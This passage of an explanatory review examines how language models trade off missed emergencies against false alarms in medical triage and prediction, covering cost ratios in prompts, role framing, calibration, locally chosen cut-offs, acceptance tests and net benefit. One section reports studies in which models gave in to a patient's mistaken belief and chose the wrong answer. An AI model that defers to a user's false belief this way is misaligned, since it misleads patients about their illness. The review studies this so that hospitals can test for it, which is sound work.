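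ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ × (P_after − P_before).

C is the model's agreement with the clinician, P is the agreement between its own repeated runs, and λ is the weight given to P. Kohane set λ to 1 and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Agreement with the clinician before examples | After examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
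| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The examples seem to have helped one model and made the other two worse. The differences are uncertain because each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.17. A small change in the clinician's priorities, putting every patient with eye pain first, changed the ranking of the models considerably.

The index can also rise when a model follows the clinician less. If agreement with the clinician falls by 0.10 but agreement between runs rises by 0.30, the ACI is +0.20, although the model has only become more consistent in its disagreement. Reporting the two parts separately is safer.

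Basu's study used newer models and examined patients' own statements instead of clinicians' priorities. But it included only two patients, while the earlier work used 62 scenarios and 200 pairs, so it gives less evidence of how models handle the variety of real cases.

### Roles that change the errors

A prompt can shift the balance between errors even when nobody means it to express a preference. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions about a dental treatment that tries to keep a tooth's inner tissue alive. They asked each question repeatedly, with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist."

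With the role, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "no" to 10.2 percent of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", up from 3.7 percent. Its rate of wrong "yes" answers stayed at 1.6 percent. DeepSeek-V3's rate of wrong "yes" answers instead fell from 10.3 to 6.3 percent, and it never wrongly answered "no". A wrong "no" could lead to an unnecessary root canal, and a wrong "yes" could mean trying to save tissue that is already dead.

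None of these changes within a model was statistically significant. Gemini's errors rose from 4 to 11 out of 108 answers, based on the reported percentages. Because each question appears nine times in that analysis, a change on a single question could explain the whole increase. This result is a reason to check both error rates after adding a role, but it doesn't establish that this role makes Gemini more cautious.

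Framing had a much larger effect in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system for reviewing blood cultures at Stanford. One model judged whether doctors had good reason to order each test, and a second model checked the first one's judgments. The first model consistently agreed with the doctors when its prompt said that it was judging their orders. The second model overruled the first in nearly every case when its prompt included a warning that the first might make mistakes.

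The researchers then removed both cues and asked only whether the patient met the criteria for an unnamed test. The system recognized 77.4 percent of the appropriate orders (24 of 31) but only 36.1 percent of the inappropriate ones (13 of 36). Part of this leniency came from a rule outside the models, which approved an order if any single note in the patient's record seemed to justify it, and some patients had nearly 500 notes. Changing this rule mattered more than changing the prompt. Requiring 10 percent of the notes to agree changed the recognition rates to 71 percent for appropriate orders and 50 percent for inappropriate ones, and requiring a majority changed them to 0 and 97 percent.

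Harada (2026), in *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations*, compared roles that did express a priority. GPT-5.2 Pro played four kinds of physician and answered 28 invented emergency cases twice in each role. Two of the physicians put safety first and two tried to save resources. In each pair, one was busy and the other had time.

| Role | Average tests ordered | Broke a safety rule | Failed to escalate for a sicker patient |
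|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, saves resources | 1.95 | 8 of 56 | 10 of 16 |
| Has time, saves resources | 3.00 | 0 of 56 | 10 of 16 |
| Busy, safety first | 3.38 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 16 |
| Has time, safety first | 4.32 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 16 |

The safety rules covered serious mistakes, such as giving blood thinners before ruling out a torn aorta or leaving out adrenaline for anaphylaxis. Only four of the 28 cases had such a rule, and the published severity scores are consistent with the model breaking all four in both runs when given the busy, resource-saving role. In that role, the model therefore appears to have made a serious mistake in every case that tested for one. The 14 percent rate hides this because it is calculated over all 28 cases.

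The last column comes from pairs of cases in which the second patient was clearly sicker, for example because of shock or low oxygen. Under both resource-saving roles, the plan for the sicker patient was often not urgent enough or lacked an essential step. A user who wanted fewer tests would probably not have wanted this. A stated cost for each unnecessary test would at least have separated the wish to save resources from the treatment of patients in shock.

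Harada also simulated a system that starts with the busy, resource-saving role and switches to the busy, safety-first role after a warning sign. It ordered 2.14 tests on average and broke no safety rules. But breaking a rule was itself a warning sign, so the system always replaced the answers that would have counted against it. On the pairs of cases, where the warning signs matched the scoring less closely, it failed in 2 of 16.

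### Whether agents keep their priorities in a discussion

Some systems give copies of a model different priorities and let them discuss a decision. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the copies keep their priorities. Three agents, all running the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. They then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either the ratings alone or the ratings with arguments.

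The researchers measured whether each agent gave its own concern more weight than the other two agents gave that concern. Three agents in four situations produced 12 comparisons.

| Stage | Priority clearly kept | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The agents had lost most of their priorities, although every round repeated the description of their role. When the clinic was heading for long overtime, their ratings ended up further apart than they had started, so the agents had not simply compromised. The discussion also weakened their response to the clinic's situation. A description with long waits raised the rating for waiting time by an average of 0.59 points before the discussion, but by only 0.29 or 0.19 afterwards.

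In a second experiment, agents with the roles of patient, physician and operations manager chose between ways of running an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. The options' waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of their choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role. Preference weights fitted to the other four would mostly reflect the order of the options.

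Both experiments concern planning, not diagnosis, and a larger model might stay in its assigned role better. On this evidence, the safer approach for a team that reviews patients together is to collect each agent's ratings before the discussion and average them, which brings the ratings closer but keeps their order.

### Preferred outcomes and preferred diagnoses

A patient may express a preference about outcomes or a belief about what is wrong, and a model should treat these differently. Suppose a patient has a 12 percent chance of a serious infection, and the model counts missing an infection as five times as bad as treating unnecessarily, so it recommends treatment at 16.7 percent or above. If the patient says "I would much rather take antibiotics I don't need than miss an infection", a ratio of 10:1 might be appropriate. That ratio would lower the threshold to 9.1 percent, so the model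 should recommend treatment, but the chance of infection would still be 12 percent.

If the patient says "I'm sure it's an infection", the threshold should not change. The probability should change only if the statement contains evidence, for example that the symptoms are the same as in a previous infection. A model that raises its estimate to 20 percent just because the patient sounds certain will make the same decision to recommend treatment as a model that respected a preference, even though it made a mistake about the illness. If a patient's insistence that it is only a virus lowers the estimate to 5 percent, the model will withhold treatment even at 10:1.

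*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, June 2026) measured how often models give in to a patient's mistaken belief. The study used 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a US medical exam data set. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in a three-round conversation, and the tested model then chose one of four answers. In half of the experiment, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other half, the patient firmly believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasized the facts that supported it, without leaving out those that contradicted it.

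| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a mistaken patient | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

If the errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief, since each case has three wrong answers. The actual share ranged from 47 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some exam questions ask about treatment instead of diagnosis. A patient's wishes can legitimately count in treatment decisions, but each question still has one correct answer.

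Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Asking them to separate facts from opinions before deciding made four of the six models less accurate.

Zuo and colleagues got larger gains by giving the finished conversation to o1-mini, a reasoning model, for the final answer. Accuracy with mistaken patients rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at the exam, since it also raised accuracy with neutral patients. When o1-mini gave only the final answer, a mistaken patient still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. When it also held the conversation, the drop was 2.1 points, from 87.2 to 85.1 percent. Some of the lost accuracy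 therefore seems to come from the questions a weaker model asks and the replies it gives during the conversation.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and o1-mini's small drop suggests that newer reasoning models may resist a patient's mistaken belief much better. Newer models could still confuse beliefs with preferences, but neither this experiment nor Basu's collected the probabilities needed to detect that. A direct test would ask a model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, with and without the patient's statement. A preference about outcomes should change only the decision, though listing numerical costs has shifted some models' stated probabilities.

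Such a test should include both patients' opinions and their preferences, because fixing how a model handles one can worsen how it handles the other. For example, telling the model to ignore a patient's opinions might keep them from biasing the diagnosis, but it might also lead the model to ignore the patient's wish to avoid surgery.

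## Choosing where to apply the costs and testing the result

A hospital that has chosen a cost ratio can apply it in four ways. It can write the costs into the prompt, write the matching probability threshold into the prompt, use ordinary software to compare the model's stated probability with a cut-off, or train the model on decisions that reflect the ratio (fine-tuning). None of these will help if the model ranks patients badly.

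| Where the ratio applies | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in the prompt | A ratio and a capable model | Nothing | The model moves too little, too far or the wrong way |
| Threshold in the prompt | The ratio converted to a probability | Nothing, but the model has one step fewer to do | The model ignores the threshold or misjudges the risk |
| Cut-off outside the model | A separate probability for each patient | Every decision follows the cut-off | The stated probabilities don't match the real risks |
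| Fine-tuning | Many example decisions and access to training | Nothing until someone tests it | The model copies the examples' mistakes, or the ratio changes |

In the triage experiment, most models with reasoning followed both kinds of prompt fairly well, and most without reasoning followed neither. Applying the cut-off outside the model avoids that problem because software makes the comparison. It also leaves a clear record and lets the hospital change the ratio without editing the prompt. If deferral is an option, the software needs two cut-offs.

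The disadvantage is that the model no longer makes the decision it explains. A model that would have advised waiting might explain to a patient why they should go to the emergency department. The cut-off also discards some information. In the February tests, models' decisions contained evidence about the patient that their stated probabilities left out.

Yamin and colleagues mention fine-tuning in the triage paper but don't test it. *Self-Interpretability* showed that GPT-4o can learn an arbitrary set of weights from 50 example choices, so training can change how a model weighs things. But a model trained on one hospital's past decisions would also learn that hospital's misjudgements of risk, and a change of policy might require new training.

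### Why calibration matters

A ratio of 5:1 gives a threshold of 0.167 for the patient's real chance of illness. The same threshold is right for a model's stated probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 17 percent of the patients to whom the model gives a 17 percent chance of illness are ill.

Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30 percent chance of an emergency, but only 8 percent of them have one. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, sending one of these patients to the emergency department has an average cost of 0.92 and keeping them at home has an average cost of 0.40, so they should stay at home. The hospital sends them all in because the model's estimate is above the cut-off of 0.167. At the real risk, that decision would be right only if a missed emergency were at least 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

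A model that follows a cost prompt perfectly would make the same mistake. Its recovered ratio would still be 5:1, because that ratio is calculated by comparing the model's decisions with its own probabilities. If the requested and recovered ratios match, then the model followed the instruction, but the hospital still needs data on real outcomes to find out whether patients get the trade-off it wanted.

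A model can rank patients correctly and still mislead them about their risk. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The area under the ROC curve stays the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk is told his risk is 4 percent and declines a biopsy.

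Most of the models in the triage experiment were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues sorted each model's probabilities into ten bands and compared the average in each band with the share of cases in that band that counted as emergencies. The overall share of emergencies was 11 percent in the main set and 51 percent in the larger one, partly because of how the sets were designed. The larger set counts borderline cases as emergencies, so a model that assigns them a 50 percent probability, in line with the physicians' doubts, will seem to underestimate the risk. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own patients.

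The errors can be very large on real records. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, on 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. They gave it 18 facts about each patient and asked for the chance of death, using four prompts. ChatGPT's areas under the ROC curve were 0.86 to 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a conventional model trained on other patients from the same hospitals. The thresholds they called optimal were 0.74 to 0.88 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for the conventional model.

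Kuo and colleagues did not formally analyse calibration, and they warn against treating these thresholds as direct evidence of miscalibration. But the error rates they report are direct evidence of it. With the simplest prompt, those rates imply the following counts.

| ChatGPT's stated chance of death | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| 86% or more | 149 | 65 (44%) |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 (20%) |
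| Below 50% | 198 | 3 (2%) |

The model greatly overstated the risk in the upper two groups. This may be partly because the researchers gave it all 435 patients in a single table with each prompt. Two of the other three prompts also included example patients, all of whom had died.

The study's "optimal" thresholds are not the best for a hospital with a 5:1 cost ratio. According to the paper, they maximize the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of survivors correctly identified) minus 1, but in its own results a threshold of 0.50 scores higher on that index for three of the four prompts. The published thresholds make sensitivity and specificity nearly equal. At 5:1, the published threshold of 0.86 for the simplest prompt misses 21 deaths and raises 84 false alarms, for a total cost of 189. A threshold of 0.50 misses 3 deaths and raises 154 false alarms, for a total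 cost of 169. Lowering the threshold to the formula's 0.167 could catch at most three more deaths and would add a false alarm for every survivor scored between 0.167 and 0.50.

Calibration was much better in a study of another kind of brain haemorrhage. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to estimate the risk that a patient's brain would later lose part of its blood supply. They asked three times, using data up to the first, third and fifth days. The main analysis covered 201 patients, 60 of whom had this complication.

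The probabilities were close to the observed frequencies at the first stage and somewhat too high by the third. The published calibration figures imply that a stated 30 percent at the third stage corresponded to a real risk of about 24 percent. A hospital with a 5:1 ratio would need a cut-off of about 0.21 or 0.22 there instead of 0.167. This correction is small compared with the one ChatGPT needed in the other study, and a hospital couldn't have known in advance which correction it would need.

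### Setting a cut-off from local cases

Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off using a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The hospital states its cost ratio, collects the model's probability for each case, and calculates the total cost at every possible cut-off. Suppose it has 200 reviewed cases, 20 of them emergencies, and a cost ratio of 5:1. Three of the possible cut-offs give these invented results.

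| Cut-off | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 45 |

The hospital should choose 0.3. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3 keeps 27 more patients at home, of whom 2 (7 percent) have an emergency. That is below the 16.7 percent at which referral becomes worthwhile. Raising it again to 0.5 keeps another 19 at home, of whom 4 (21 percent) have an emergency, so the hospital should refer those patients. This method finds the stated probability at which the real risk crosses 16.7 percent, even if the stated probabilities are wrong.

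A cut-off of 0.3 corresponds to a stated ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3:1. The hospital still considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a false alarm, but this model's risk estimates are too high, and the lower ratio compensates for that. Yamin and colleagues say that the hospital can apply the result either as a cut-off outside the model or as a ratio in the prompt. The prompt version works only if the model follows ratios accurately and uses the same probabilities when it decides. A colleague who finds 2.3 in the prompt may also take it for the hospital's policy or "correct" it to 5, so the hospital should record both numbers.

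The choice of cut-off is unstable when the sample has few emergencies. The comparison between 0.3 and 0.5 depends on only 4 emergencies and 15 other patients, so the 5-point difference in cost has a standard error of about 11. Without two of those four emergencies, 0.5 would have had the lower cost. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* warns of this instability in small and moderate samples. The chosen cut-off will also look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, so the hospital should set aside some reviewed cases for testing.

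A change in the patients can also make the cut-off wrong. Suppose emergencies become half as common, while the spread of the model's probabilities within each group, emergencies and other cases, stays the same. The expected costs of the three cut-offs are then 52.5, 32.5 and 27.5, and 0.5 is the best. This could happen if a hospital sets its cut-off on emergency department patients and then uses it for a telephone advice line.

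A new model version or a new prompt may change the probabilities assigned to the same patients, so the old threshold may no longer be valid. Kuo and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.74 with one prompt and 0.88 with another to get nearly the same sensitivity and specificity from one model.

A single cut-off corrects only errors that are similar for all patients. If a model overstates the danger of facial weakness and understates that of asthma, as ChatGPT Health may have done, lowering the cut-off to catch asthma attacks will also send in more patients with facial weakness. Separate cut-offs for each complaint would help, but each would need enough emergency cases involving that complaint.

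### An acceptance test

Before using a model, a hospital should test the whole system on reviewed cases that played no part in choosing the prompt or the cut-off. It should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The evidence on how models follow costs suggests these steps:

1. Request several ratios, including ones the hospital would never use, such as 1:1 and 1:5. Recover the ratio behind the decisions each time and compare it with the requested one.
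2. Look for patients who move the wrong way. When the cost of a missed emergency goes up, nobody should switch from referral to staying at home.
3. Calculate the total cost at the hospital's own ratio from the clinicians' verdicts. Compare it with current practice, with referring everyone and with referring nobody.
4. Reword the prompt in several ways and repeat the first three steps.
5. Compare missed emergencies and false alarms across groups of patients, for example by age, sex, language and main complaint.
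6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, its reasoning level or the prompt.

The first step includes unlikely ratios because a model that ignores the prompt can appear to follow it when the hospital asks only for ratios near the model's default. The best measure of any gap is the number of patients it affects.

The second step needs a comparison with chance, since models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose 12 patients get a different decision when the ratio goes from 5:1 to 10:1, and three of them switch from referral to home. If about three patients also switch from referral to home between two runs of the 5:1 prompt, the wrong-way switches are probably noise. If none do, the model may be misreading the costs.

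If the cut-off is outside the model and each patient has one stored probability, the first two steps are guaranteed to succeed. In that case, the hospital should focus on the total cost, rewording the question about probability, and comparing groups.

Ay and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Thinking's probabilities were fairly stable across repeated runs. They asked it about 20 patients at all three stages, with three runs each, and the probabilities differed by an average of 3.9 percentage points between runs. A difference of that size rarely matters for a patient at 60 percent, but it can change the decision for one at 15 percent when the cut-off is 16.7 percent. The model's separate confidence rating was much less stable. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong, so a hospital shouldn't use that rating to decide which cases need a second look.

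Rewording can have larger effects. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the prompt was paraphrased. The three tasks were judging whether a patient's chart supported an instruction, judging whether an answer about a chart was correct, and finding the type of multiple sclerosis recorded in a note. The table shows how often answers changed with prompts optimized only for accuracy.

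| Model | Chart supports instruction | Answer is correct | Type of multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25% | 45% | 17% |

More accurate prompts were not reliably more stable. When the researchers optimized for accuracy and stability together, answers changed less often in eight of the nine combinations, but some of these gains came with lower accuracy. For Llama on the first task, the rate of changed answers fell from 31 to 4 percent, while accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent. A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly stable, so a hospital should judge stability together with accuracy.

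The study comes from a company that sells chart-reading software, used only 50 cases per task in this comparison, and didn't involve triage or costs. Its findings are still a good reason to test paraphrases, particularly if different departments adapt the same prompt.

When rewording a cost prompt changes the model's advice, the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If the advice for ten patients switches to referral and the advice for another ten switches to staying at home, the overall trade-off is about the same, though individual patients are getting arbitrary advice. If all twenty switch to referral, the new wording has lowered the threshold for referral. Recovering the ratio under each wording distinguishes the two cases.

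Comparing groups can reveal that the same cut-off treats them differently. Suppose a stated risk of 30 percent means a real risk of 17 percent for men but only 8 percent for women. A cut-off of 30 percent then applies a ratio of about 5:1 to men and 11.5:1 to women, although nobody chose that difference. To detect such a difference, the hospital needs enough emergencies in each group. If a model catches all 10 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If it catches all 20 in a larger test, the rate could be as high as 14 percent. To rule out a miss rate above 5 percent, the model would have to catch all 59 emergencies in a test of that size.

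The last step assumes that the hospital knows when the model has changed. Both brain haemorrhage studies used ChatGPT's website, which didn't reveal the exact version. A hospital should use a fixed version where it can. Otherwise it should rerun the test on a schedule, with the same set of cases each time to detect changes in the model and some recent cases to detect changes in the patients.

### Who should set the ratio

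Yamin and colleagues argue that no set of costs is right for everyone. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public-health payer could reasonably want different ones. They recommend giving a system its priorities before it advises anyone. If the priorities are missing, the system should ask for them or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Someone still has to choose how strongly that default favors safety. Cost ratios of 5:1 and 100:1 both put safety first, but the system would refer patients at a 17 percent risk under the first and a 1 percent risk under the second.

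The patient has the strongest claim to set the preference when they bear most of the harm from either error. In the biopsy example, Vickers and colleagues describe the preference as the doctor's, often shaped by discussion with the patient. A patient with school-age children may want a biopsy at a fairly low risk of cancer, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want one only at a higher risk. For such discussions, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* recommends giving the patient the risk itself instead of a label such as "high risk".

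In triage, an unnecessary visit also takes staff time from other patients, which a worried person at home has little reason to consider. Hospitals and payers do consider it, but payers also save money when people stay at home, and a ratio chosen to save money could easily pass for a clinical judgement once it is in a prompt. One sensible arrangement is for clinicians and patient representatives to agree on a published range, and for the hospital to choose a default within it. Patients could then choose a different ratio within the range when the decision mainly affects themselves.

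Few people can name a cost ratio when asked, but it can be worked out from their answers to easier questions. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer. That means a threshold of 10 percent and a ratio of 9:1, because nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary. In triage, someone who would send up to six patients to the emergency department to find one emergency has a ratio of 5:1. Another way to find the ratio is to start with risks at which the decision is obvious, such as 2 and 98 percent, and move inward until the person is no longer sure.

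Evidence about a treatment can also narrow the choice. In another of their examples, a drug prevents 10 percent of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1 percent of users. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is at least 10 percent, because at that risk it prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. If it prevents 20 percent of heart attacks, the threshold falls to 5 percent. A trial can estimate both the reduction in heart attacks and the rate of side effects, so the patient only has to judge how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack.

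The committee's stated cost ratio can be checked against its consequences. In the invented example, moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1 would catch 2 more emergencies but cause 25 more unnecessary visits. The hospital could ask its committee whether it would accept that trade. If the committee says yes, it is treating a missed emergency as at least 12.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, whatever ratio it gave before. People's stated preferences can differ from those their choices reveal, just as a model's can, and it is better to find that out before the system goes into use.

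Weights could also come from professional consensus. In diabetes care, the Glycemia Risk Index summarizes two weeks of blood sugar readings in one number. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how 330 clinicians ranked the readings of 225 adults who used insulin, and how researchers fitted a formula to predict those rankings. The index therefore reflects the clinicians' collective judgement of how bad low blood sugar is compared with high blood sugar.

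*What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial language models with this index. The researchers had the models judge invented patients with type 1 diabetes two at a time, and ranked the patients from the results. The newer models' rankings agreed with the index better than the older models' did. But by making small changes to the patients' readings, the researchers found cases in which models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index. Overall agreement can hide such differences, because many pairs of patients would be ranked in the same order under any sensible weighting.

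The disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong, since the index reflects clinicians' rankings and not what later happened to the patients. But a clinic that has adopted the index as its standard can't assume from similar rankings that a model uses the same weights as the index.

### Comparing policies without an agreed ratio

Sometimes the parties will not agree on a ratio, but they may still agree on a policy. Net benefit makes this easy to check. It counts the ill patients a policy finds and subtracts its false alarms at an exchange rate, which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe as a clinical judgement. For n patients,

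net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / n,

where w is the odds at the decision threshold, or cFP/cFN. At 5:1, w is 0.2. The cut-off of 0.3 in the invented example finds 17 of the 20 emergencies and raises 25 false alarms, so its net benefit is (17 − 5) / 200, or 0.06. That is as good as finding 6 emergencies per 100 patients without any false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 100 patients at four ratios.

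| Policy | 2:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 | 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer at 0.1 or above | −3.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Refer at 0.3 or above | 2.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Refer at 0.5 or above | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Refer everyone | −35.0 | −8.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Refer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At any one ratio, net benefit ranks the policies in the same order as total cost, but the table has the advantage of covering several ratios at once. The cut-off of 0.3 is the best of these policies for every ratio between 3.75:1 and 12.5:1, so a payer who wants 4:1 and a patients' group that wants 12:1 can both support it.

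A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) limits the plot to clinically reasonable thresholds. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20 percent, because they think it would be unreasonable to require a higher risk of serious cancer before accepting a biopsy. In their example, using the prediction model has a higher net benefit than performing a biopsy on everyone, except at thresholds below 2 or 3 percent. At a threshold of 10 percent, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any serious cancers.

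The usual curve applies each threshold directly to the model's stated probabilities. At 5:1, it would use 0.167 for the invented hospital instead of the better cut-off of 0.3, so a poorly calibrated model looks worse than it would with a locally chosen cut-off. This result is right for a hospital that plans to use the formula. A hospital that has chosen its own cut-off should compare fixed policies, as in the table, or correct the probabilities before plotting the curve.

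Ay and colleagues drew decision curves for GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists, with "treatment" defined as marking a patient for closer monitoring or more scans. The model did better than marking everyone or no one, especially at low to moderate thresholds, and its curves largely overlapped with the specialists'. It labeled 3 to 12 percent of the patients who went on to have the complication "low risk", compared with 12 to 23 percent for the specialists. It also labeled fewer of the patients who stayed well "low risk", about 31 percent compared with 53 percent. The researchers attribute these differences to a more cautious threshold rather than better prediction. Comparing only the missed cases would therefore have made the model look like the better judge of risk.
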